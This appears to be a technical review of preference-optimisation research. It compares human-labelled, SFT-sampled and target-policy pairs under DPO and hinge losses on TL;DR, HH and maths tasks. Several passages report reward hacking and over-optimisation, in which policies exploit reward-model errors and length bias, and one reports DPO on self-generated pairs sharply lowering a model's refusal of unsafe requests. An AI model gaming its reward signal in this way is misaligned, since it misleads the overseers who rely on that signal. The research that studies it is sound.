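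| Responses used | Ranking | Pairs per prompt | Proxy reward model (%) | PaLM 2 judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from the SFT policy | First round only | 4 | 88.6 | 68.5 |
| 8 from the SFT policy | Tournament | 7 | 90.7 | 68.6 |
| 64 from the SFT policy | First round only | 32 | 88.9 | 68.8 |
| 64 from the SFT policy | Tournament | 63 | 91.1 | 71.1 |
| 8 of 64, by rejection sampling | First round only | 4 | 92.4 | 71.9 |
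| 8 of 64, by rejection sampling | Tournament | 7 | 93.4 | 71.7 |

Increasing the number of first-round pairs from 4 to 32 raised the judge's win rate by only 0.3 points. The number of pairs is therefore unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on HH, although nobody ran this test there.

The same results weaken the case for rejection sampling. In the main comparison, target-policy pairs came from 64 candidates and SFT-sampled pairs from only eight. With all 64 candidates and a full tournament, SFT sampling reached 71.1%, closing about three quarters of the gap between 68.5% and the target-policy result of 71.9%. The two methods also need a similar number of reward-model calls, 63 and 67 per prompt. The later rounds of a tournament compare responses that have already won, so, like target-policy pairs, they have good responses on both sides. This supports the idea that the policy learns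 more from pairs of better responses, but a tournament over SFT samples provides most of the benefit without acceptance probabilities. Rejection sampling does need only 4 pairs per prompt instead of 63, so training takes less compute.

### How independent the evaluators were

For each training run, Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the highest win rate according to the proxy reward model. The proxy reward model had also labelled the sampled pairs, so models trained on those pairs were learning its preferences. A model trained on human-labelled pairs was learning human preferences instead, so its best checkpoint by another standard may have had a lower proxy win rate. The proxy scores are therefore the weakest evidence in the experiment. On HH, they rose by 33.5 points between human-labelled and SFT-sampled pairs, more than twice the rise in win rate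 under the PaLM 2 judge.

The gold reward model is not fully independent of the proxy model, because both were trained on the same comparisons. Any systematic bias in the labellers' choices would therefore probably show up in both. On held-out HH pairs, the gold model matched the human choice 70.2% of the time, barely more often than the proxy model. In some other experiments, a gold model supplies the preference labels and so defines the true reward, but this one did not.

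Length is one such bias. Stiennon and colleagues treated it as a confounder because people may prefer a longer summary just because it covers more of the post. They estimated that, at 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the gap between their supervised model and their model trained on human feedback. Liu and colleagues don't report output lengths or correct for them, so some of the improvement could come from longer responses.

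The PaLM 2 judge may have added to the problem on HH. The longer reply wins in all three worked examples in its prompt. One winning reply lists risotto as a sweet curry, yet is praised in the explanation for offering "specific and diverse uses" of a spice mix. The worked examples for TL;DR are more balanced, and several of their explanations list conciseness as a strength. If training on the sampled pairs made the assistant's replies longer, this judge would have favoured them, and Mechanical Turk raters might have done the same.

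### Later comparisons

Xiong and colleagues avoided some of these problems when they compared RSO with DPO on HH prompts, using a newer policy of 3 billion parameters. A model of the same type, fine-tuned on HH's chosen replies, wrote two responses to each prompt, and these formed the baseline pairs in place of the human-labelled set. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, labelled the pairs and also served as the gold evaluator. DPO therefore trained on labels that matched the final test, while RSO had to rely on a reward model's approximation of them. Xiong and colleagues even used UltraRM to pick the best DPO checkpoint.

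RSO still narrowly beat DPO, with an average gold reward of 2.25 against 2.15. The SFT policy scored 0.27. When GPT-4 compared RSO with DPO on 100 prompts, RSO won 36, lost 30 and tied 34, a difference that could easily be chance. On prompts from UltraFeedback, which neither model had trained on, RSO won 25 and lost 21. Its responses were also longer, averaging 275 against 241, and Xiong and colleagues suspect that UltraRM favours long answers. The baseline responses came from a model closely related to the SFT policy, so the result fits Liu and colleagues' finding that target-policy sampling adds little on HH once the responses come from a similar model.

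The results for the multi-step version of RSO are better evidence for sampling close to the target policy. Its responses had an average length of 240, almost the same as DPO's, so length can't explain its higher gold reward (2.59). It won 37 of GPT-4's comparisons against DPO and lost 24.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*. They generated eight responses to each HH prompt, kept four by rejection sampling (RSO), and compared the resulting models with ones trained by their own method, DoRA, which gives more weight to examples that resemble human-preferred responses. With a version of DPO that learns from a ranked list, RSO had a win rate of 54.0% and DoRA 58.5%. The paper concludes that RSO is consistently worse, but with one of the three losses RSO had the higher win rate, 46.5% to 43.5%. Rejection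 sampling had little to select from because it kept four of only eight responses, and the test included no model trained on ordinary SFT-sampled pairs.

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) separately tested the move away from human-labelled pairs on TL;DR, with Pythia-2.8B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge. After DPO on the human-labelled pairs, the model's summaries won 30.5% of comparisons with the summaries that labellers had chosen. With responses sampled from the SFT policy and scored by a reward model, the win rate was 41.0%. This gain of 10.5 points is much larger than the 1.3 points Liu and colleagues found on the same dataset, and it contradicts their human raters, who preferred the model trained on human-labelled pairs.

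The training loss also changed. Training on the sampled responses used a form of DPO that fits the reward model's graded scores over several responses at once, which gives the policy more information than a single winner and loser. This may account for some of the 10.5 points. Even so, the result suggests that switching away from the human-labelled set matters beyond HH.

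## Does the choice of loss change which source wins?

On TL;DR and HH, the choice of loss doesn't change which source wins. With all three of Liu and colleagues' losses, the automatic evaluators ranked target-policy pairs first and human-labelled pairs last. The loss did affect the size of the gaps, and on news articles one loss changed the order.

### Two kinds of classifier

Liu and colleagues treat preference training as a classification problem in which the model predicts which of two responses people prefer. DPO uses logistic regression. It converts the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the SFT policy into a probability, and maximises the probability of the observed labels. SLiC's hinge loss comes from the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to put every example on the correct side of a boundary by a fixed margin. Examples that already meet the margin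 add nothing to the loss.

SLiC is only "almost" an SVM version of DPO, because it compares raw log-likelihoods. Liu and colleagues therefore added a normalised hinge, which uses the same h as DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge-norm}} = \max\big(0,\; 1-\gamma\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

This is the version that Guo and colleagues, and later *BPO* (2024), call SLiC.

The temperature γ, which Liu and colleagues tune separately from the sampling β, sets how large a gap the loss requires. A larger γ penalises a wrongly ordered pair more heavily, which amounts to trusting the labels more. Both hinge losses fall to zero once the gap reaches 1/γ. On TL;DR, with the sampling β fixed at 0.5, Liu and colleagues tried γ at 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, and 0.05 gave the highest win rate. At that value, 1/γ is a gap of 20 in log-likelihood, or a probability ratio of nearly 500 million. Long responses can reach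 such ratios because their probabilities are products over many tokens. Zhao and colleagues had used a gap of 1.

Logistic regression estimates how often one response beats another, so a pair in which one response wins 99% of the time should end up with a wider gap than a pair in which it wins 60%. With a hinge loss, the best gap for either pair on its own is exactly 1/γ, so a hinge loss doesn't recover the target optimal policy, even with perfect data.

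### SLiC on human-labelled and SFT-sampled pairs

Zhao and colleagues had compared two of the sources on TL;DR a few months earlier, using the plain hinge loss and a 770-million-parameter policy. They evaluated each model with an 11-billion-parameter pairwise ranker, which compared its summaries with those Reddit users had written.

| Training after SFT | Data | Ranker win rate (%) | Average words |
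|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.0 | 23.6 |
| More fine-tuning | Chosen responses from human-labelled pairs | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| More fine-tuning | Best of 8 SFT samples, by pointwise reward model | 63.2 | 27.7 |
| More fine-tuning | Best of 8 SFT samples, by pairwise ranker | 65.4 | 28.3 |
| SLiC | Human-labelled pairs | 82.9 | 41.0 |
| SLiC | SFT-sampled pairs, by pointwise reward model | 82.4 | 38.4 |
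| SLiC | SFT-sampled pairs, by pairwise ranker | 86.2 | 38.0 |

Learning from rejected responses mattered much more than the source of the pairs. SLiC on human-labelled pairs scored 31 points higher than fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. The two sources were only about three points apart, and human-labelled pairs even scored slightly higher than SFT-sampled pairs when the labels came from the pointwise reward model, which scores one summary at a time.

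Training converged reliably on SFT-sampled pairs but was much less stable on human-labelled pairs. With the human-labelled pairs, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer even though the loss included SLiC's regularisation term. Zhao and colleagues suspect that responses written by other models caused this. They used the ranker to pick a checkpoint at which the length had grown only moderately, so the 82.9% depends on stopping at the right time.

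The ranker is a poor measure for this comparison because it also labelled the pairs behind the best result, which could inflate the advantage of SFT-sampled pairs. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the plain hinge, however, the gap was smaller under their proxy reward model (3.2 points) than under the separate PaLM 2 judge (6.8 points). In Zhao and colleagues' human evaluation, raters preferred the model trained on SFT-sampled pairs for 73% of 100 posts, but the alternatives were the reference summary and two fine-tuned models, not the model trained on human-labelled pairs.

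### The three losses side by side

These are the PaLM 2 judge's win rates for the two hinge losses in Liu and colleagues' experiment, in percent.

| Task | Loss | Human-labelled | SFT-sampled | Target-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Plain hinge | 60.5 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| TL;DR | Normalised hinge | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 |
| HH | Plain hinge | 15.7 | 30.7 | 32.6 |
| HH | Normalised hinge | 22.9 | 36.0 | 38.6 |
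| News articles | Plain hinge | 33.6 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| News articles | Normalised hinge | 33.9 | 40.6 | 42.2 |

On HH, the source mattered about twice as much as the loss. Going from the worst source to the best added 16 to 17 points under every loss, while going from the worst loss to the best added 8 to 9 points for every source. Even the plain hinge loss on SFT-sampled pairs (30.7%) beat DPO on human-labelled pairs (24.0%).

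On TL;DR, the choice of source made a difference of about 4 points with DPO or the normalised hinge loss, and 9 with the plain hinge loss. The choice of loss made a difference of 7 points on human-labelled pairs, whose responses other models had written, but less than 3 on either kind of sampled pairs.

The plain hinge accounts for nearly all of the spread between losses. DPO and the normalised hinge were about a point apart on TL;DR and never more than 3.6 points apart on HH, so the comparison with the SFT policy seems to matter more than the choice between logistic regression and an SVM. Human raters judged only models trained with those two losses, and under both they preferred the model trained on target-policy pairs. With the normalised hinge, they chose it 46% of the time on TL;DR and 33% on HH, against 21% and 13% for the model trained on human-labelled pairs.

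The results for news articles are less consistent. Replacing human-labelled pairs with SFT-sampled ones lowered the score by 0.4 points under the plain hinge, but raised it by 1.3 under DPO and 6.7 under the normalised hinge. The 0.4-point drop is small enough to be noise. Still, an experiment with only one of these losses could have shown either no benefit or a large one.

The plain hinge loss also shows how misleading the reward models can be. On TL;DR, it had the highest proxy win rate for every source (86.9%, 90.2% and 93.4%) and the highest gold win rate, yet the PaLM 2 judge ranked it last every time. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. That explanation is less convincing for human-labelled pairs, where the proxy reward model only selected the checkpoint and provided no training labels. A length bias in both reward models could explain the pattern for all three sources.

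Some of the plain hinge's poor performance may also be due to tuning. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.05 for all three losses, which gave the plain hinge 20 times the margin that Zhao and colleagues chose. Liu and colleagues also dropped SLiC's regularisation term, but this probably made little difference. When they tried weighting the term from 0 to 500 on SFT-sampled pairs, the judge's score stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%.

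Later work suggests that tuning can account for many reported differences between losses. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight losses on fixed sets of pairs, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. After tuning, no loss beat DPO. The main remaining difference was that pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the two responses' scores, did better than pointwise losses, which raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately. The study did not include a hinge loss, but both of Liu and colleagues' hinge losses are pairwise.

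Liu and colleagues' statistical argument for target-policy pairs concerns maximum-likelihood estimates. A hinge loss does not maximise a likelihood, but with the normalised hinge, switching from SFT-sampled to target-policy pairs still added 2.4 points on TL;DR and 2.6 on HH, slightly more on average than with DPO. Like the tournament results, this suggests that target-policy pairs help mostly because they show the policy better responses.

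### What the losses do with unlikely responses

Leaving aside SLiC's regularisation term, all three losses update the policy in the same direction:

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L} = w\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The gradients of the three losses differ only in the weight w. For DPO, w is γσ(−γm), where m = h(y_w) − h(y_l), so it shrinks gradually as the policy separates the two responses. For the normalised hinge, w is γ until m reaches 1/γ and zero after that. The plain hinge works the same way but uses the gap in raw log-likelihood.

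Suppose the SFT policy gives the chosen response a log-likelihood 30 lower than that of the rejected one. DPO and the normalised hinge subtract this difference, so both start from m = 0. At γ = 0.05, the plain hinge raises the gap from −30 until it reaches +20. If the chosen response had started 20 ahead, the pair would have produced no gradient. The plain hinge therefore requires the largest change for chosen responses that the model would rarely write, which are more common when other models wrote them. Long responses also start at a disadvantage, because each extra token lowers the log-likelihood. Where people preferred the longer summary, the plain hinge would have required an especially large change, which may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues' summaries kept getting longer.

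DPO can also lower the likelihood of both responses in a pair, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found this on average across a test set. Some of this decline is correct, because the target policy itself can make a preferred response less likely. In the earlier three-response example, B beats A 73% of the time, but B's probability falls from 0.30 under the SFT policy to 0.27 under the target policy because C is better still. More generally, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over samples from the reference policy equals −KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which can't be positive. Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average log-likelihood of responses sampled from the reference policy. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes this explanation to later work by Rafailov and colleagues.

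The decline becomes a problem when the probability moves to bad responses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe one way this can happen, which they call the squeezing effect. A language model computes a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Lowering the log-probability of one token by gradient descent also raises the scores of the others, in proportion to their current probabilities. Here is one large step, starting from four possible tokens:

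| Token | Before | After pushing down S | After pushing down P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| R | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| S | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Pushing down S, which had only 1% of the probability, also lowered Q and R, and all the lost probability went to the likely token P. Pushing down P raised the others. Rejected responses from another model often contain tokens like S, while a model's own samples contain more tokens like P.

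The example leaves out the push on the chosen response. If both pushes applied to the same next-token choice and training could adjust each score freely, the side effects would cancel and the chosen token would always gain. In real responses the pushes come after different words, so the side effects may not cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in practice.

They tested the idea by running DPO on 5,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback, with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The likelihood of nearly every response they tracked fell, including rephrasings of the chosen one. The exception was the sequence made of the model's most likely token at each step, whose average log-likelihood rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes over the data). They then tried fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, to make the rejected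 ones more likely. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with one fine-tuned on chosen responses alone. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. This suggests that Liu and colleagues put human-labelled HH pairs at a disadvantage by fine-tuning only on the chosen replies.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs in mathematics

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes three related problems with DPO: a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses, degradation into merely suppressing them, and dispersion of probability onto responses outside the data. Yan, Miao and colleagues show that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss's gradient with respect to that probability grows without limit, while the gradient for the chosen response vanishes. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the two gradients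 are always equal in size with respect to log-probabilities, and they also find in the appendix that token-level gradients are on the same scale.

Their experiments are more informative. They generated eight answers to each MATH problem with Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese-English model, and had GPT-4 pick the best and worst to form a pair. For comparison, they replaced the chosen answers with the dataset's solutions, replaced the rejected answers with those of Qwen-7B, a weaker model, or made both replacements. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks on MATH and on SuperCLUE-Math, which they used only for testing.

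| Chosen from | Rejected from | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen-7B | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen-7B | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

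Yan and colleagues conclude that any off-policy data weakens DPO. The 13B results support this most clearly, but the "on-policy" answers in that experiment came from the 33B model, because the 13B model couldn't produce enough good ones. With fully off-policy pairs, the 33B model scored only 1.3 points lower on MATH and tied on SuperCLUE.

For both models, the chosen answers became less likely only when the chosen and rejected answers both came from Baichuan2-33B, the best-performing setup. This fits the KL argument and means that a fall in the chosen answers' likelihood is not a reliable sign of harm. The likelihood of the rejected answers fell least in that setup, as Yan and colleagues' explanation predicts.

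They also tried SLiC on the 33B model. It scored within 0.6 points of DPO on both benchmarks, at 29.3% and 79.7%.

### When the model's own pairs are too similar

Sampling both responses from one model makes the rejected response more likely under that model, but the pair may then be too similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on similar pairs can also lower the chosen response's likelihood. In the paper's simplest experiment, training a model to answer "No" rather than "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". The update follows the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers. When those representations are similar, much of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may favour a word with the opposite meaning.

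They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on human-labelled pairs of responses from various other models caused no such drop and raised the likelihood of the chosen responses. So the off-policy pairs were safer in this case. Changing the loss might not have helped, since the theory applies to any loss that depends on the difference in log-likelihood between the chosen and rejected responses, including SLiC.

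Researchers are still modifying DPO to control these effects. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces the gradient from rejected responses that are already very unlikely, and *SquaredPO* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues) replaces the KL penalty with a different divergence. Razin and colleagues changed the data rather than the loss, keeping only the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least similar in the model's internal representations. DPO then raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised the rate, but by less.

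## How much of the difference comes from the labels?

The 15.6-point gain that Liu and colleagues found on HH when they switched to SFT-sampled pairs could have come from the new responses, the new labels or both. Researchers could separate these causes by changing only the labeller in one experiment and only the responses in another. The second experiment could, for example, use one reward model to rank both the dataset's responses and the SFT policy's own samples.

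Researchers have run the second kind far more often, since automated labels are cheap. *DCRM* (2025), which sorts preference datasets by response source and labelling method, notes that a reward model or AI judge typically supplies the labels even when the two responses come from different models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses one reward model to check whether the chosen responses in many public datasets score higher than the rejected ones. Such work can show that responses matter, or that one automated judge is better than another. In *AIR* (2025), changing only how the AI judge annotated 14,000 pairs raised the average benchmark score by 1.78 points. But none of this work measures the value of human labels. UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4, so when Sun and colleagues relabelled it with PairRM, they replaced one automated judge with another.

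### The same responses with different labellers

The best-known comparison of human and AI labels on identical pairs is by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, relabel the human-labelled pairs from TL;DR and HH. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a small PaLM 2 policy by reinforcement learning. Human evaluators compared the policies' outputs.

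| Task | AI labels beat SFT | Human labels beat SFT | AI labels beat human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| Helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Outside harmless dialogue, none of the differences between human and AI labels was statistically significant. In harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless for the policy trained with AI labels, compared with 76% for the policy trained with human labels and 64% for the SFT policy. Lee and colleagues found that combining the two kinds of label gave no improvement over human labels alone. They estimate that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

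With its best prompts, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels 78% of the time on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with an estimated 73–77% agreement between people on the same dataset. However, the 78% comes only from pairs where the human labeller was confident, which are presumably easier.

Less accurate labels did surprisingly little damage. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7% of the summary pairs, yet a policy trained from its labels still beat the SFT policy 68% of the time, against 71% with the larger labeller. (The difference was not significant, with a p-value of 0.07. In another test with two policies, the one with more accurate labels did win significantly more often.)

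Random labelling mistakes can be fairly harmless because they weaken a preference without reversing it. If a labeller flips each label with probability e, a response that should win with probability P wins with probability e + (1 − 2e)P. With e at 0.2, an 88% chance of winning becomes 73%. Under Bradley-Terry, the apparent gap in reward shrinks from 2 points to about 1, but the better response is still more likely to win. Mistakes that always favour one kind of response, such as longer ones, don't average out.

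Lee and colleagues trained reward models on both sets of labels, then used those models to score new responses from the policy. Their experiment therefore shows that AI labels can replace human ones for training a reward model, but not what would happen if DPO trained directly on the relabelled pairs.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) come closer to that test in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on only 500 human-labelled pairs to distinguish chosen from rejected responses using the language model's internal activations. They then used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs for DPO and similar methods. On HH, the probe agreed with the human labels just 57–62% of the time. The resulting models consistently beat models trained directly on the same 500 human labels, and in most settings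 they were competitive with models trained on 50 to 100 times as many.

The judge in these comparisons was another language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, which makes the HH results hard to interpret. When Galatolo and Beloucif used Qwen 3 14B to label HH pairs, its labels matched the human ones 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. On Nectar, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, the match was 90%. If Qwen 2.5 14B matches human labels on HH equally poorly, its judgements are weak evidence of whether people would prefer the trained models. The low agreement may be because HH combines two labelling instructions. People chose the more helpful reply in part of the dataset and the less harmful one in the rest.

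The reverse arrangement, human labels on the SFT policy's own responses, is rare. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a set of about 11,000 such pairs. After DPO on them, a 7-billion-parameter model beat its SFT starting point by 64 to 36. But no second model was trained on the same pairs with reward-model labels, so the result can't show whether the human labels were worth paying for.

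In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared direct labels with reward-model rankings, using AI labels in place of human ones. They sampled summaries of Reddit posts from an SFT model (Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters) and had GPT-4o pick the better summary in each pair. DPO on these labels gave a 56.8% win rate against human-written summaries. They then trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and used it to rank samples from the same SFT model. DPO on those rankings gave 58.8%. GPT-4o also judged both win rates, which may have favoured the model trained directly on its labels. The reward-model rankings had an advantage too, because each pair consisted of the best and worst of 25 samples. Still, DPO did no worse on the reward model's rankings than on GPT-4o's own labels.

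### Why a copy might teach more than the original

This is puzzling because a reward model trained on human labels contains no new human information. Processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any (the data processing inequality). Sampling responses from the policy adds no new human judgements either.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that, in an ideal case, training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it produces the same policy as DPO. Both DPO and reward-model training look for a reward function that makes the human labels as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. In DPO the policy itself defines that function, so finding one gives the other. If every reward function the reward model can represent also corresponds to some policy, both methods have the same optimal reward function. Optimising a policy against that function then gives the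 DPO policy. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and policies flexible enough to reach the optimum.

In practice the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR by both routes, using the same human comparisons, SFT checkpoint, DPO loss and training settings. These are the models' win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three training runs.

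| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on SFT-sampled pairs | 56.1% | 60.8% |

A second pass over the human-labelled pairs raised the smaller model only to 52.2%, so the number of training steps doesn't explain the gap. The number of prompts doesn't explain it either, since win rates rose by about half a point when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the sampled data by adding prompts from the SFT dataset. However, they did not match the pairs for how different the two responses were. Each SFT-sampled pair again consisted of the best and worst of 25 responses, which should make the differences between them clearer than in most human-labelled pairs.

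Noise in the human labels might explain part of the gap. A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so its ranking of a pair can be more reliable than the single human label attached to that pair. If each person picks the majority's choice with probability p, independently of other people, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Bai and colleagues found 63% agreement on HH, which implies that p is about 0.75, so even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match only about 75% of individual labels. Liu and colleagues' reward model matched 70%. If all pairs were equally difficult and the model's errors were independent of the labellers', it would have matched the majority's choice about 89% of the time.

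On TL;DR, people agree more often (73–77%), which puts p between 0.84 and 0.87. The reward model's 73% match there would mean it picked the majority's choice 82–84% of the time, slightly less often than a single labeller. Relabelling should therefore reduce label noise on HH but not on TL;DR, which fits the much larger gain on HH. This estimate is rough, because real pairs vary in difficulty and a reward model learns any bias its labellers share. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) also reports many concerns about the quality of the HH data.

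But DPO also fits one model to thousands of noisy labels, so the policy could average them in the same way. Averaging therefore can't be the only reason a separate reward model learns more from them.

### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

Liu and colleagues proposed in the RSO paper that this may be because comparing two responses is easier to learn than generating good ones, but they did not test the idea directly. Swamy and colleagues developed it into a hypothesis about how much data each task needs.

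Many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. If good summaries follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. The policy that writes such summaries may be much more complicated, and DPO has to search for it among all the policies the network can represent. With a reward model, training needs to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, which is a much smaller set. On this account, the reward model adds no information but narrows the search, so the same labels can produce a better policy.

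Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. So judging these summaries seems to need less capacity than writing them.

They also predicted that the benefit would disappear on tasks where judging was no easier than generating, and tested two such tasks. In one, the model had to summarise each post in two words. DPO gave a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round on the DPO model's own samples, ranked by a reward model, raised it only to 23.2%. With full summaries, the same extra round had raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 49.7% to 59.3%.

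The other task used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a hidden reference summary's wording appears, in order, in the model's summary. A reward model would need access to the hidden references to judge perfectly, and a model with that access could copy them. The extra round lowered the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass over the original pairs raised it to 0.358.

Both tests have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the original pairs may already have included most of the plausible answers. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the references will rank summaries badly, and no theory predicts much benefit from bad rankings. Swamy and colleagues fairly present their hypothesis as the one they failed to disprove.

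Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) raise the main objection in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They accept that a separate reward model usually ranks responses better than a DPO policy does, but deny that this is because the policy also has to learn to generate. DPO's reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, so a policy can rank correct answers above wrong ones while still almost never producing them. To separate the two by a margin δ, it only needs to multiply the probability of correct answers by exp(δ/β). If δ/β is 2, the probability rises by a factor of about 7, for example from one in a million to seven in a million.

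Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B with the DPO loss to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new networks, the trained policy ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But it generated no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

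Razin and colleagues instead blame the policy's reliance on particular words. A separate reward model scores a response from the model's internal representation of it, and paraphrases tend to have similar representations. A policy's reward comes from the probabilities it gives to the exact tokens, so raising the reward for one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models were more accurate than policies on paraphrased or translated responses. The policies did as well or better on unfamiliar subjects (mathematics and code).

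This undermines a simple version of the argument, that a policy can't learn to judge responses well without also learning to write good ones. It does less to weaken the claim that learning to write well takes more data than learning to judge. The Hamiltonian experiment even illustrates the danger of training directly on fixed pairs, since DPO can fit the labels almost perfectly without improving the model's output. Both sides would also expect that, in most cases, training a separate reward model makes better use of the same human labels.

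### A comparison where human-labelled pairs held their own

That advantage does not appear in every experiment. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares two Qwen2.5-7B models trained on HH. The first was trained with DPO on the human-labelled pairs. The second was trained with online DPO, in which the current policy wrote the responses and a reward model trained on the same human data labelled them. GPT-5.2 preferred the first model to the SFT baseline 84.3% of the time and the second 81.7% of the time. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 69.1% and 68.9%.

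The online method did not perform best, even though it had the advantage of using responses from the policy itself. Qwen2.5-7B is a much stronger starting point than the 770-million-parameter T5 in Liu and colleagues' main experiment, so the value of relabelled samples may depend on the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated how much individual pairs help training and found that a pair that helps one model can harm another.

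In *Ultra-DPO*, He and colleagues got their best result by training on the human-labelled pairs throughout while also rewarding the policy's own samples, using DPO's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. This method won 87.8% of comparisons on HH. Lee and colleagues had found no benefit from combining human and AI labels, but they used both kinds to train a reward model, whereas the policy in *Ultra-DPO* kept learning directly from human choices.

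### Copying the reward model's mistakes

A policy trained on a reward model's labels learns the reward model's mistakes along with its correct judgements. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels doesn't show how serious those mistakes are, because some disagreements come from noise in the human labels. That accuracy also applies only to responses like those the reward model trained on. The model may be less accurate on SFT samples, which come from a different distribution.

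Later reward models do only a little better on this kind of test. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a series of reward models on 26 million curated preference pairs. People verified some of the labels, and language models supplied the rest under human guidance. Their 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 scored 93.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and 70.6% on a benchmark of real human preferences. An older 70-billion-parameter model scored higher on RewardBench (95.1%) but only 64.2% on human preferences. A high RewardBench score therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model's labels will match people's choices.

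Choosing the highest-scoring responses makes the problem worse, as it did for best-of-N on maths problems. If true quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of the top response's apparent lead over a typical one is error, on average. Continued training towards higher scores can lead the policy to responses where error dominates. The reward model's score then keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

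Using HH, He and colleagues trained policies with different penalties for leaving the reference policy, then checked whether each policy favoured the responses that people had chosen in held-out pairs. For the methods that relied on a reward model, agreement with people eventually fell below 50% as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, even though the reward model was built from the same kind of human labels. He and colleagues conclude that part of the gain in reward came from exploiting the reward model's errors. When human-labelled pairs were kept in training, agreement stayed above 55%.

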